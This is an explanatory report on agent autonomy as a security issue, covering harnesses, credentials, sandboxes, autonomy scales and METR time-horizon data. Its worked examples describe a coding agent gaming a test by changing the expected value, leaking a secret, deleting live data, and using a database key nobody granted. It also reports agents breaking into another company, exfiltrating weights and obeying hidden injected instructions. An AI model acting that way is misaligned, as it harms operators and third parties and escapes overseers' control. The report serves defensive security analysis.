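# Growing autonomy in frontier AI agents as a security concern distinct from model proliferation

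## Two security questions: who holds the model, and what the model does

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build them at great expense. For most of the field's short history, the security worry has been who can obtain such a model, whether by stealing it, downloading it after an open release or imitating it, and what they will do with it. A second worry has emerged as developers have connected models to tools and left them to work on their own for longer. A model that never leaves its developer's computers can still send commands to other people's computers, and some of those commands may be ones nobody wanted.

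Frontier AI agents increasingly choose and carry out actions without a person directing or approving them. Is this autonomy a security problem in its own right, or mostly another form of the old problem of who holds the model? If it is a problem in its own right, how can security practice limit, supervise and stop systems that act wrongly, and recover from what they do?

### Weights, and what it means to run a model

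A modern AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that data passes through layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by neurons, and that each weight is the strength of a connection between two units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, so that later outputs improve. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. At the end, the developer has weights that can produce fluent text and working code, although no programmer wrote those abilities by hand.

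The finished weights are computer files, so copying them costs very little compared with making them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has a copy avoids that cost and needs only enough computing power to run the model.

Running a model, which engineers call inference, means passing an input through those numbers to get an output. For a language model, software turns the input text into tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model then produces new tokens one after another, and the software turns them back into text. This process only produces text, so an output that contains an instruction to delete a folder does not itself delete the folder.

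Most customers of a frontier developer never have access to the model's weights. They send text to servers that the developer controls, which run the model and send text back. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them.

### How a harness turns a model into an agent

A model's text leads to action only when a program reads it and carries it out. That program is the harness, which some researchers call scaffolding. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, separates the model and its weights from everything fixed in the agent: the standing instructions, the code that routes the model's requests to tools, and the code that extracts the final answer.

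An agent is a model connected to software and tools in this way, so that it can take a series of actions toward a goal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body with six large AI companies as members, acknowledges that the term has no settled definition and uses it for any system that uses external tools to pursue goals for a user. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the condition that the system works with little to no human oversight. The Forum's broader definition is more useful for thinking about security, because the people running an agent can change how much oversight it gets without changing the system itself. For example, the user of a coding tool can stop checking each step.

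Suppose a company sells invoicing software. Its code lives in a repository, a shared store of every version of every file. The repository also holds several hundred tests, which are small programs that each check one piece of behaviour. One test fails because an invoice with a discount comes out a cent too high. A programmer opens a coding agent on her laptop and asks it to fix the failing test.

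*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that follows in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt containing the programmer's request, a list of the available tools, and a description of the machine and of what the agent may do there, such as which folders it can write to. It sends the prompt to the model, which outputs either a message for the programmer or a request to use a tool. In this case, the model outputs a request to run the tests. The harness runs them, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The model next outputs a request to read the file that calculates discounts, and the harness adds the file's contents to the prompt too. The agent then edits the code, runs the tests again, finds a new failure that the edit caused, and makes a second edit. The cycle stops when the model's output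 contains no tool request, only a closing message that reports the repair.

The agent reads, chooses an action, acts and reads the result, then repeats the cycle. According to *How OpenAI Codex Works*, from the software engineering newsletter ByteByteGo, the model does the reasoning at each step, while the harness executes the commands, collects the output, manages permissions and determines when the loop ends.

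A single request can run the loop many times, and Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the programmer. She may have to approve some of those calls or none, depending on how she has set up the harness. Everything the agent reads is added to one running text, so a file written by a stranger can end up next to the programmer's own request. A coding agent's main output is usually the code it has changed on the machine, and a closing message that reports a successful repair doesn't prove that the repair is good.

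The model and the harness can run in different places. Codex's harness can run on the programmer's laptop while inference happens on a distant server, and she can switch the harness to any other server that accepts the same format of request. When the agent edits the discount file, it changes the invoicing company's code, but the model's weights stay on the server.

### Credentials, sandboxes and least privilege

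How much harm a mistaken command can do depends on where the harness runs it and which account it uses. A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or token, that proves to a system which account is making a request. Permissions determine what that account may do, such as read certain files, change others, or spend up to a limit. The receiving system checks the credential and the permissions, but it usually can't tell whether the command is a mistake.

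The programmer's laptop holds credentials that let her change any repository the company owns, open the live customer database to look into an occasional billing complaint, and publish new versions of the software to customers. She needs all of these for her job, but the agent doesn't need the database or the publishing key to fix a rounding error. If the harness runs commands under her account and those credentials are accessible, the agent can use them anyway.

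This is why people who secure agents spend so much time on accounts and tokens. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, describes them as the layer through which a deployed agent acts. The point also came up at a May 2026 workshop held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Cutting one machine off from the network may not contain a compromised agent that can reach several connected services. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, NIST's report on the workshop includes revoking credentials among the areas that need more attention.

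A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting other systems. For the coding agent, it might be a closed-off part of the laptop that holds a temporary copy of the repository, with no network connection and no access to the programmer's other files. If the agent deleted everything in the sandbox, the original repository would be unaffected.

A sandbox only restrains what runs inside it, though. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers the command-line tool that comes with the harness, and that tools users add from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. If the programmer has connected her agent to the company's cloud account through such a tool, the sandbox doesn't restrict those requests. The prompt also describes the sandbox to the model, but this description only informs the model's choices. The model can still produce a command that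 the description rules out, and then only software outside the model can block it.

Least privilege is an older rule that gives each person or program only the access its current task needs. Under this rule, the coding agent would have a copy of one repository, permission to run the tests, and a token that lets it propose a change but not deploy it to the company's product. The token would expire when the job was done, and the agent would have no access to the database key.

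The Frontier Model Forum illustrates the benefit of least privilege with an attack that hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads. The attack might do little to an agent in a tight sandbox with narrow permissions, but it could leak data or alter systems if the agent had broad access to files and stored credentials. Least privilege is less convenient, however, because some repairs need a new software library, which an agent with no network connection can't fetch. Somebody then has to fetch it by hand or widen the agent's access, and a busy programmer will probably widen the access.

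None of these measures is specific to AI. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee as head of the Frontier Model Forum, argued that new capabilities do not by themselves require new security practices, and that access controls, layered defences and continuous monitoring still provide much of the protection. He made a partial exception for the model and the harness, which fail in ways that are hard to predict and that traditional security never had to handle. Sandboxes and permissions belong to the more predictable part of the system, and they can limit the damage from a bad command even if nobody predicted it.

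### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security has three classic aims. Confidentiality means information reaches only those entitled to it. Integrity means data and systems change only in authorised ways. Availability means data and systems work when people need them.

Copying a model's weights is first of all a loss of confidentiality. The original files are unchanged and the developer's service keeps running, so the developer may not notice the theft for some time. An intruder with the right access could also tamper with the weights, which would damage their integrity, but a thief has no need to. Later harm could be very large and of any kind, but it depends on what the new holder does with the model. Developers who publish their weights give up this confidentiality on purpose and cannot recall the copies.

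The coding agent can do all three kinds of damage in an afternoon. Suppose it is looking for the cause of the failure and prints a settings file containing the database password into a test log that outside contractors can read. The company has lost a secret that has nothing to do with AI. Or suppose the agent makes the test pass by raising the expected total by a cent, and wrong invoices go out to customers. This failure of integrity is especially bad because the agent has altered the test the company relies on to catch errors. In a worse case, the agent tries to give the test a clean database, finds a credential on the laptop, and empties the live database instead of a practice one. Customers can't log in, and if the backups are poor, their records are lost too.

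In these cases, nobody copied the model's weights, which stayed in the developer's data centre, perhaps under excellent protection. No outsider broke into the invoicing company, and every command came from an account with permission to give it.

Official guidance has started to cover such events. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test highly capable agents. The three were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and NIST. (The agencies write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of AI, following a September 2026 executive order reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*.) National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains how the agencies distinguish cybersecurity incidents,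 in which a system or its information is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source. In a control incident, the system takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, and breaches the limits that the operator set. One event can be both, for instance when an agent breaks into another company's computers.

NIST may adopt a similar division in its general guide to incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, because a technically secure system can still cause harm.

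An agent can harm organisations that had no part in running it. TechRadar's list of those affected in 2026 includes Hugging Face, the model-sharing site that OpenAI's agents broke into in July, and by the writer's account none of the companies on the list was training or testing an agent when it was harmed. An agent can also reach model weights. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the October practices recommend that operators pay particular attention to channels through which agents could copy weights. If an agent used such a channel, the failure to control it would also lead to the loss of the model.

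## What autonomy means, and how it differs from capability and authority

Autonomy is the extent to which an agent chooses and carries out actions without a person directing or approving them. If the programmer at the invoicing company names the line of code to change and confirms each command before it runs, her coding agent has very little autonomy. If she only asks for a passing test and lets the harness run whatever the model requests, the same agent has a good deal of autonomy, because it decides what to try and when.

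Capability, authority and running time are easy to mistake for autonomy. Capability is what the model could do in a suitable harness without restrictions. Authority is what the agent's accounts, credentials and permissions allow it to read, change or spend. Each can change on its own. A better model raises capability even if the programmer still confirms every command. A colleague who copies the key to the live database onto her laptop raises the agent's authority without making it more capable. Slow tests can stretch a job from a minute to an hour without the agent making any more decisions.

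Companies already separate ability from permission when they manage people. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a governance framework from ExxonMobil, points out that an employee may be fully able to do a task alone and still need approval for it. Authority comes from an institution. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of a police officer's power to make arrests, which a person does not gain by being good at catching burglars.

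Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how long the company's coding agent works before it stops, which is easy to record but which the paper calls an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A more capable model may finish the same work sooner, and so may a harness that splits the job among several agents. The shorter running time would then suggest less autonomy, even though nobody is supervising more closely.

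### Where published definitions disagree

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, defines autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as "the extent to which an AI agent is designed to operate without user involvement". An agent keeps the same capacity when a user starts checking its work, but a developer can quickly change how much user involvement it is designed to need. The EU's AI Act includes both ideas, referring to independence from human involvement and to the capability to operate without human intervention.

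Other definitions of autonomy include the difficulty of the task. NIST's 2005 guidance on unmanned systems grades autonomy partly by how complex the mission is and how difficult the environment is. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses the word for successive stages of ability, from reasoning to acting through tools to working in groups of agents. These stages are a reasonable way to sort attacks, but they leave no way to describe a very capable agent that has to ask permission before every step.

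*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that help run online services, ties autonomy to authority instead. It ranks systems by the strongest action they take without a new human decision. The lowest-ranked systems score data they are given. The next level makes recommendations, followed by systems that investigate with read-only access, and then systems that carry out actions a person has approved. The highest-ranked systems detect faults and apply reversible repairs from a list approved in advance. Of the 22 language-model systems audited, 14 only gave advice, six investigated without changing anything, and two could make changes.

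An investigator that picks its own queries all night ranks in the middle here because it can only read, though by Feng and colleagues' definition it could have the highest level of autonomy. The ranking by authority is probably the better guide to how much damage a system could do. But a company that wants to reduce the risk has to know whether to take away a credential or add a supervisor, and it can't work that out from a single number that combines authority and autonomy.

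*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates autonomy from authority. An agent may have permission to take part in an action, such as publishing software, but still have to wait for a person before the action goes ahead. However, the top two of the paper's five autonomy levels still refer to authority. At one, the agent can act within bounded authority, and at the other it can also delegate some of that authority to other agents.

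Definitions of autonomy also differ on agents that ask for help. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a scale by Mirsky on which an agent reaches a higher level only when it can recognise that a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a human. The study's agents sent email, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but they couldn't reliably tell when to defer, so the study places them below that level. For Feng and colleagues, an agent that hands control back more often has less autonomy. An agent that continues when it should ask can therefore be low on Mirsky's scale and high on theirs. Mirsky's scale measures skill at knowing when to defer, and a lack of that skill is a good reason to supervise an agent more closely.

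### Five roles for the user

Such scales are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and particularly to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea equipment. Parasuraman and colleagues later added types of automation to the levels. For example, a machine can gather and analyse nearly all the information while a person makes every decision. Other work concerns the human's role in the loop of machine actions: a person may approve each action, be able to veto it, be informed afterwards, or be absent.

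The best-known descendant is the scale for self-driving cars, which distinguishes cars by who drives, who takes over when something goes wrong, and how restricted the surroundings are. A single scale works fairly well for cars because the task is always driving. Zheng and colleagues object to copying it for AI agents because it conflates what a system can do with what it is allowed to do. The same coding agent may fix a rounding error in the morning and change a live database in the afternoon.

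Feng and colleagues build their five levels around the user's role. The table applies them to the failing invoice test.

| Level and user's role | What the user does | The coding agent and the discount error |
|---|---|---|
| L1: operator | Plans and directs the work, calling on the agent for help with particular steps | The programmer looks for the error herself, asks the agent to explain a function, and accepts or rejects each line it suggests |
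| L2: collaborator | Plans with the agent, divides up the work, edits its output and can take over at any time | She corrects the agent's plan, writes the rounding rule herself and leaves the test runs to the agent |
| L3: consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads the planning and the work | The agent asks how the company rounds discounts, then makes the repair; she can pause it and request changes by message |
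| L4: approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck, needs a credential or wants to take an action that requires consent | The agent makes the repair alone and asks only before it installs a new library or submits the change |
| L5: observer | Reads the activity log and can shut the agent down | The agent repairs the code and submits the change; her only control is the off-switch |

(An "operator" here is a user who does most of the steering. In most security writing, the word means the organisation that runs the agent.)

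The difference between L3 and L4 is subtle because the agent contacts the user at both levels. At L3 it asks an open question and the answer shapes the work, whereas at L4 it has already made a choice and asks the user to approve or reject it. In Feng and colleagues' example of a research report, the L3 agent asks what the user needs from the report, and the L4 agent picks a format and asks for confirmation.

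They use these levels to argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Their example agent has the same model, tools, computer and request at all five levels, and only the user's role changes. They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which grows with the tools an agent has. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, yet it may run all day with nobody watching. Another agent may have dozens of tools but stop for feedback before using any of them.

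The argument does show that a capable agent need not be autonomous. An autonomous agent need not be very capable either, since Feng and colleagues would let a weak model work alone on a simple, well-defined job. Zheng and colleagues are stricter. They grade what an agent can do, use that grade to cap the autonomy a company may allow it, and then choose a level at or below the cap according to the risk. That is sensible advice, but nothing technical enforces the cap. A careless company can leave a poor agent unattended, so anyone assessing security should look at how the company actually runs it.

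The method Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy also depends on capability. In their "assisted evaluation", the agent first tries a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is rated L5. If it fails, the user becomes a little more involved in each round until it succeeds, and the amount of involvement needed determines its level. The result depends partly on design, since an agent that must wait for approval would be held back in the first round. But a better model in an otherwise unchanged harness might also need less help and receive a higher level, even though its developer never decided to make it more autonomous.

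### Scoring autonomy from an agent's code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, assess an agent's autonomy by reading its orchestration code, the part of the harness that routes the model's inputs and outputs and determines when to call tools or consult a person. This avoids the expense and possible harm of running the agent to see how it behaves. They developed the method on AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents.

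They score autonomy on two broad properties, impact and oversight. Impact covers the actions available to the agent and the environment in which it runs. Oversight covers how freely agents call on one another, whether the program consults a human, and whether anyone can see what the program is doing. They give each of these five attributes a lower, middle or higher autonomy score. For actions, an agent that can only converse scores low, one with a few ready-made tools scores in the middle, and one that can execute any code scores high. For human involvement, the scorer checks whether the agent is set to consult the user always, only about when to stop, or never.

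Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications. Eight got the highest score for actions, seven got the highest score for environment, and seven never consulted the user. Langflow and GPT-Academic show why the separate scores are useful. Both could run arbitrary code on the local machine with internet access, and neither had a fixed limit on how long its agents could interact. But GPT-Academic always consulted the user, while Langflow never did. In the terms used here, they had similar reach and very different autonomy. Cihon and colleagues count both properties towards autonomy, so their definition is broader than the one at the start of this section.

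The researchers agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The score fell to 0.30 for actions, partly because application developers can add their own tools and bring in other frameworks. That is low for the attribute most informative about possible harm, and ten applications is a small sample.

Cihon and colleagues list several things that are hard to see in code, even with careful reading: behaviour that only emerges in a real environment, the way an agent adjusts to its user, and the effects of its earlier actions on its later ones. Code also doesn't show the model's tendencies, including how it interprets a vague goal. It may not show how much access the agent has either, because a line that loads an access key may look the same whether the key opens one repository or every system the company owns.

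Even the human-involvement setting can overstate how much the user is involved. An agent set to "always" consult the user may carry on after a delay if its developer has also set up an automatic reply. An application can also contain one agent that talks to the user and many others that never do.

### Four hard cases

An agent might spend a week rewriting all of a company's invoicing code in a sealed environment, where it has a copy of the code but no network connection or real credentials. Nobody directs or approves its steps, so its autonomy is about as high as it can be, but its authority over anything that matters is close to zero. Feng and colleagues accept that L5 may be justified in such a setting. The danger lies in the isolation failing or in how people use the result. If the company installs the new program without reviewing it, the agent's unsupervised decisions will affect customers.

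An agent might hold administrator rights, which let it change almost anything on a server, for only ten seconds. If an engineer typed the command and the agent passed it on, the agent had almost no autonomy, and any mistake was the engineer's. If the engineer asked it to free some disk space and it deleted the backups, the agent itself chose what to delete. A measure based on running time would not distinguish these cases. The example also suggests that autonomy belongs to particular actions as much as to whole sessions. Human approval would have lowered the agent's autonomy, but it wouldn't have made the deletion any easier to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that whether someone can reverse an action depends on the tool and how hard the action is to roll back in practice, regardless of who gave permission.

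A person can approve an agent's actions without supervising them. If the coding agent requests consent for every command and the programmer clicks "yes" each time without reading, her settings still indicate close supervision, and a reader of the code would give the agent a low autonomy score. Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of L4. Zhao and colleagues' test, whether the system acts without a new human decision, gives a better answer if it doesn't count these clicks as decisions. An approval should count only if the person understood the request well enough to refuse it. By that standard, the agent operates close to L5, although the requests still leave a record and give her a chance to start paying attention.

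The definitions differ most on how to classify an agent supervised only by another model. Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be an AI, so a coding agent that submits every step to a second model could be at L1 even if no person has looked at its work all day. Under a definition that requires a person, the same agent is highly autonomous. Feng and colleagues' definition accurately describes the agent's relation to its supervisor, but a security team needs to consider the two models together, because an error that gets past both will reach the company's systems without any human decision. The second model may catch many mistakes and may be worth using, but it is still a technical safeguard, and the team should test it as one.

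### How far the deployer chooses

Because autonomy is a design decision, the organisation that deploys an agent has some control over how autonomous it is. The invoicing company can require approval for every command, or for none, without changing the model. But often nobody makes a deliberate choice. Cihon and colleagues found that most of the applications they examined kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight.

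Anthropic has a different objection. Its study of agents in use concludes that the model, the user and the product jointly shape an agent's autonomy. For example, a model may stop to ask a question when its settings would let it continue, and a user may switch on automatic approval for convenience. Most of the evidence comes from the company's own coding product, but the mechanism applies more widely. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* likewise describes an agent's behaviour as the result of several layers, so a poorly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can undermine a well-trained model.

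The harder case is an agent that acquires access nobody granted. Suppose the company deploys its coding agent at L4, allowing it to work on one repository and requiring consent for anything else. While looking for test data, the agent finds a forgotten file containing the key to the live database. It uses the key through an ordinary command tool that doesn't ask for approval. The company's settings haven't changed, but the agent has taken an action that nobody directed or approved, with authority nobody meant to give it.

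The permissions the company chose therefore differed from what the credentials on the machine made possible. Zheng and colleagues' levels of allowed autonomy would correctly record what was permitted, but not the event itself. Zhao and colleagues record the authority a system actually exercises, which is more useful here but covers only behaviour that someone has already observed.

Feng and colleagues' proposal for autonomy certificates has the same problem. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its tools and environment. A developer who added a tool that could alter a database would have to renew the certificate. An agent that finds a database key makes much the same change by itself, without anyone applying to renew the certificate.

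A defender of the design view could fairly hold the company responsible for the outcome, since it left the key on the laptop and connected the tool, and this points to the right repairs. But it is a stretch to say that the company chose a route it didn't know existed. A more capable agent will also find and use more of these routes, so settings that restrain a weak model may not restrain a strong one. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that capability and environment can influence autonomy, and they ask how a misaligned agent might exploit an inattentive user to gain more of it. As with the sandbox, a deployer can be fairly confident of its choice only where software outside the model enforces it.

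## How far autonomy has grown, and how it is measured

People who say that agents are becoming more autonomous usually cite one of three numbers: the length of task a model can complete, the time agents run without human intervention, or the number of agents running at once. These are easy to confuse, partly because the best-known one, task length, is given in hours, as running time can be. But a model that can complete long tasks may only be given short ones, an agent can run all night on trivial work, and a company can start thousands of agents that each finish within a minute.

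### How METR estimates a time horizon

The best-known measure of autonomy is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

METR explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its running results. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to do each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate for some tasks without reliable times. An agent then attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people had.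 Software scores the attempts, and reviewers look for runs that earned credit by exploiting the scoring. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from a task's length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

In the terms of the previous section, a time horizon measures capability. Nobody interrupts the agent during a test, and its actions have no consequences for anyone else. METR states in its FAQ that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously.

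### The series since 2023

Most of the values below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The value for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

| Model | Released | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
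| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The later estimates are much less certain than the early ones. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To locate a model's limit, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR (2026) had already expanded the set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took a person eight hours or more.

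In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimate of at least 16 hours. The same day, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Beyond that point the curve depends on very few tasks, so a small change in which ones a model happens to solve can move the estimate by many hours.

METR published a new round of results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers publicly available models and focuses on skills useful for AI research. The new tasks are much longer and more open-ended than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially,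 mainly where software can check the answer.

Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably a design can meet a minimum standard without being useful to a researcher.

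### How fast the horizon doubles

METR's 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suggested that growth might have sped up since 2024. In January 2026 METR calculated a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. Over one year, the horizon would grow about threefold with a seven-month doubling time, sevenfold with 131 days, and 17-fold with 89 days. Because these results differ so much, a quoted doubling time should include the years it covers.

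*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post by an outside analyst on the forum LessWrong, tests how much these figures depend on METR's choices. It repeats the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less robust, because counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger professionals worked on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

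Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. A model that goes from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours. Most of the rise from GPT-4's four minutes to o1's 40 falls in the range where difficulty hardly rises, so it probably overstates progress in those years relative to later progress.

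### Half the time, or four times in five

A 50% success rate is fine for tracking progress, but few companies would leave an agent alone on a job it fails half the time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes as more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review. The 80% horizon is far shorter. For Opus 4.5, The Decoder reports that it is 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, while the 50% horizon is almost five hours.

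The gap follows from the shape of METR's curve. If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, then

odds of success = (*h* / *t*)^*k*

where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and *k* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are 1, or a 50% chance. An 80% chance means odds of 4. The two values for Opus 4.5 imply a *k* of about 0.58, which is a shallow curve: cutting a task to half its length multiplies the odds of success by only about 1.5. If the curve held all the way to 99% success, the horizon there would be about seven seconds. Nobody should take that number literally. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Still, the calculation shows how little a five-hour horizon promises about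 reliability.

The success rate also doesn't show how much results differ between tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR's GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The agent would therefore often fail again if rerun on a task it had failed.

### Test tasks and real work

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are too artificial to reveal much about real work, and it draws much of its case from METR's own paper. Software can score every task, none involves other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize mistakes. The last point matters most for security, because an agent that breaks several things on the way to a correct answer can still get full marks. In the invoicing company, such an agent might break the customer database.

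Developers have begun to publish data on how well agents perform tasks for their own employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data from OpenAI and Google to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He finds that the task lengths extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, at the same success rate, are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

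Part of that gap arises because METR's times are closer to those of a new hire who doesn't know the code. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster, and applying the full factor of ten would leave a gap of three or four times. The long horizons in his comparison are also projections from an index, not direct measurements. The gap is probably real, since OpenAI itself reports weaker performance on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, but "33 times" is not a reliable estimate of its size.

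### A five-hour task is not a five-hour run

Suppose the invoicing company wants the software that calculates its discounts to handle yen, and a good contractor who had never seen the code would need five hours. Opus 4.5 would have a roughly even chance of finishing the job. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If Opus 4.5 were five times faster than the contractor, it would take an hour when it succeeded.

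Twelve minutes in, the agent stops to ask whether yen discounts should round to whole units, and the programmer answers. Twenty minutes later, she notices it editing the wrong file and interrupts it. It then works for another 28 minutes and finishes. The agent ran for one hour on a task that takes the contractor five, and its longest stretch without human input was 28 minutes. Had the attempt failed, the agent might have given up after ten minutes or carried on for half a day, and the time horizon wouldn't help predict which.

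An agent that runs for a long time can also be mistaken for one that can do long tasks. An agent that checks every minute whether the company's website is up can run for a whole weekend, though each check would take a person a few seconds. METR likewise treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### How long agents run in practice

The best public data on how long agents run come from Anthropic's February 2026 study. It draws on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, and on the public API, through which customers' software sends requests to Claude models. In the API data, Anthropic examined 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from many kinds of agent, but it saw each call in isolation.

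Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in a single turn, which starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns got longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

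The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. It also contrasts the longest turns with Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours, though it concedes that the two aren't directly comparable. The smooth rise is better evidence than this contrast. It fits users growing more trusting or more ambitious, but product improvements could also have caused it.

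People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that they stop checking each step and watch for trouble instead. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder jobs that need more correction. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate doesn't measure how often users stepped in before a harmful command ran rather than after.

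The agent also stopped on its own, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Requests for missing credentials or access accounted for 12% of its stops, so users regularly decide mid-task whether to give an agent more authority.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate suggests that staff intervened less because the agent had improved, not simply because they were neglecting it. But users outside Anthropic, which builds the agent, may be worse at judging when to leave it alone.

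On the API, Claude rated each tool call for risk and autonomy. Most calls were low-risk. Routine checks of a system's health scored 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while deploying fixes to live web applications scored 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk. About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one visible safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% of calls, or about 8,000 in a sample of almost a million, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, and Anthropic warns that Claude tended to identify human involvement where there was none.

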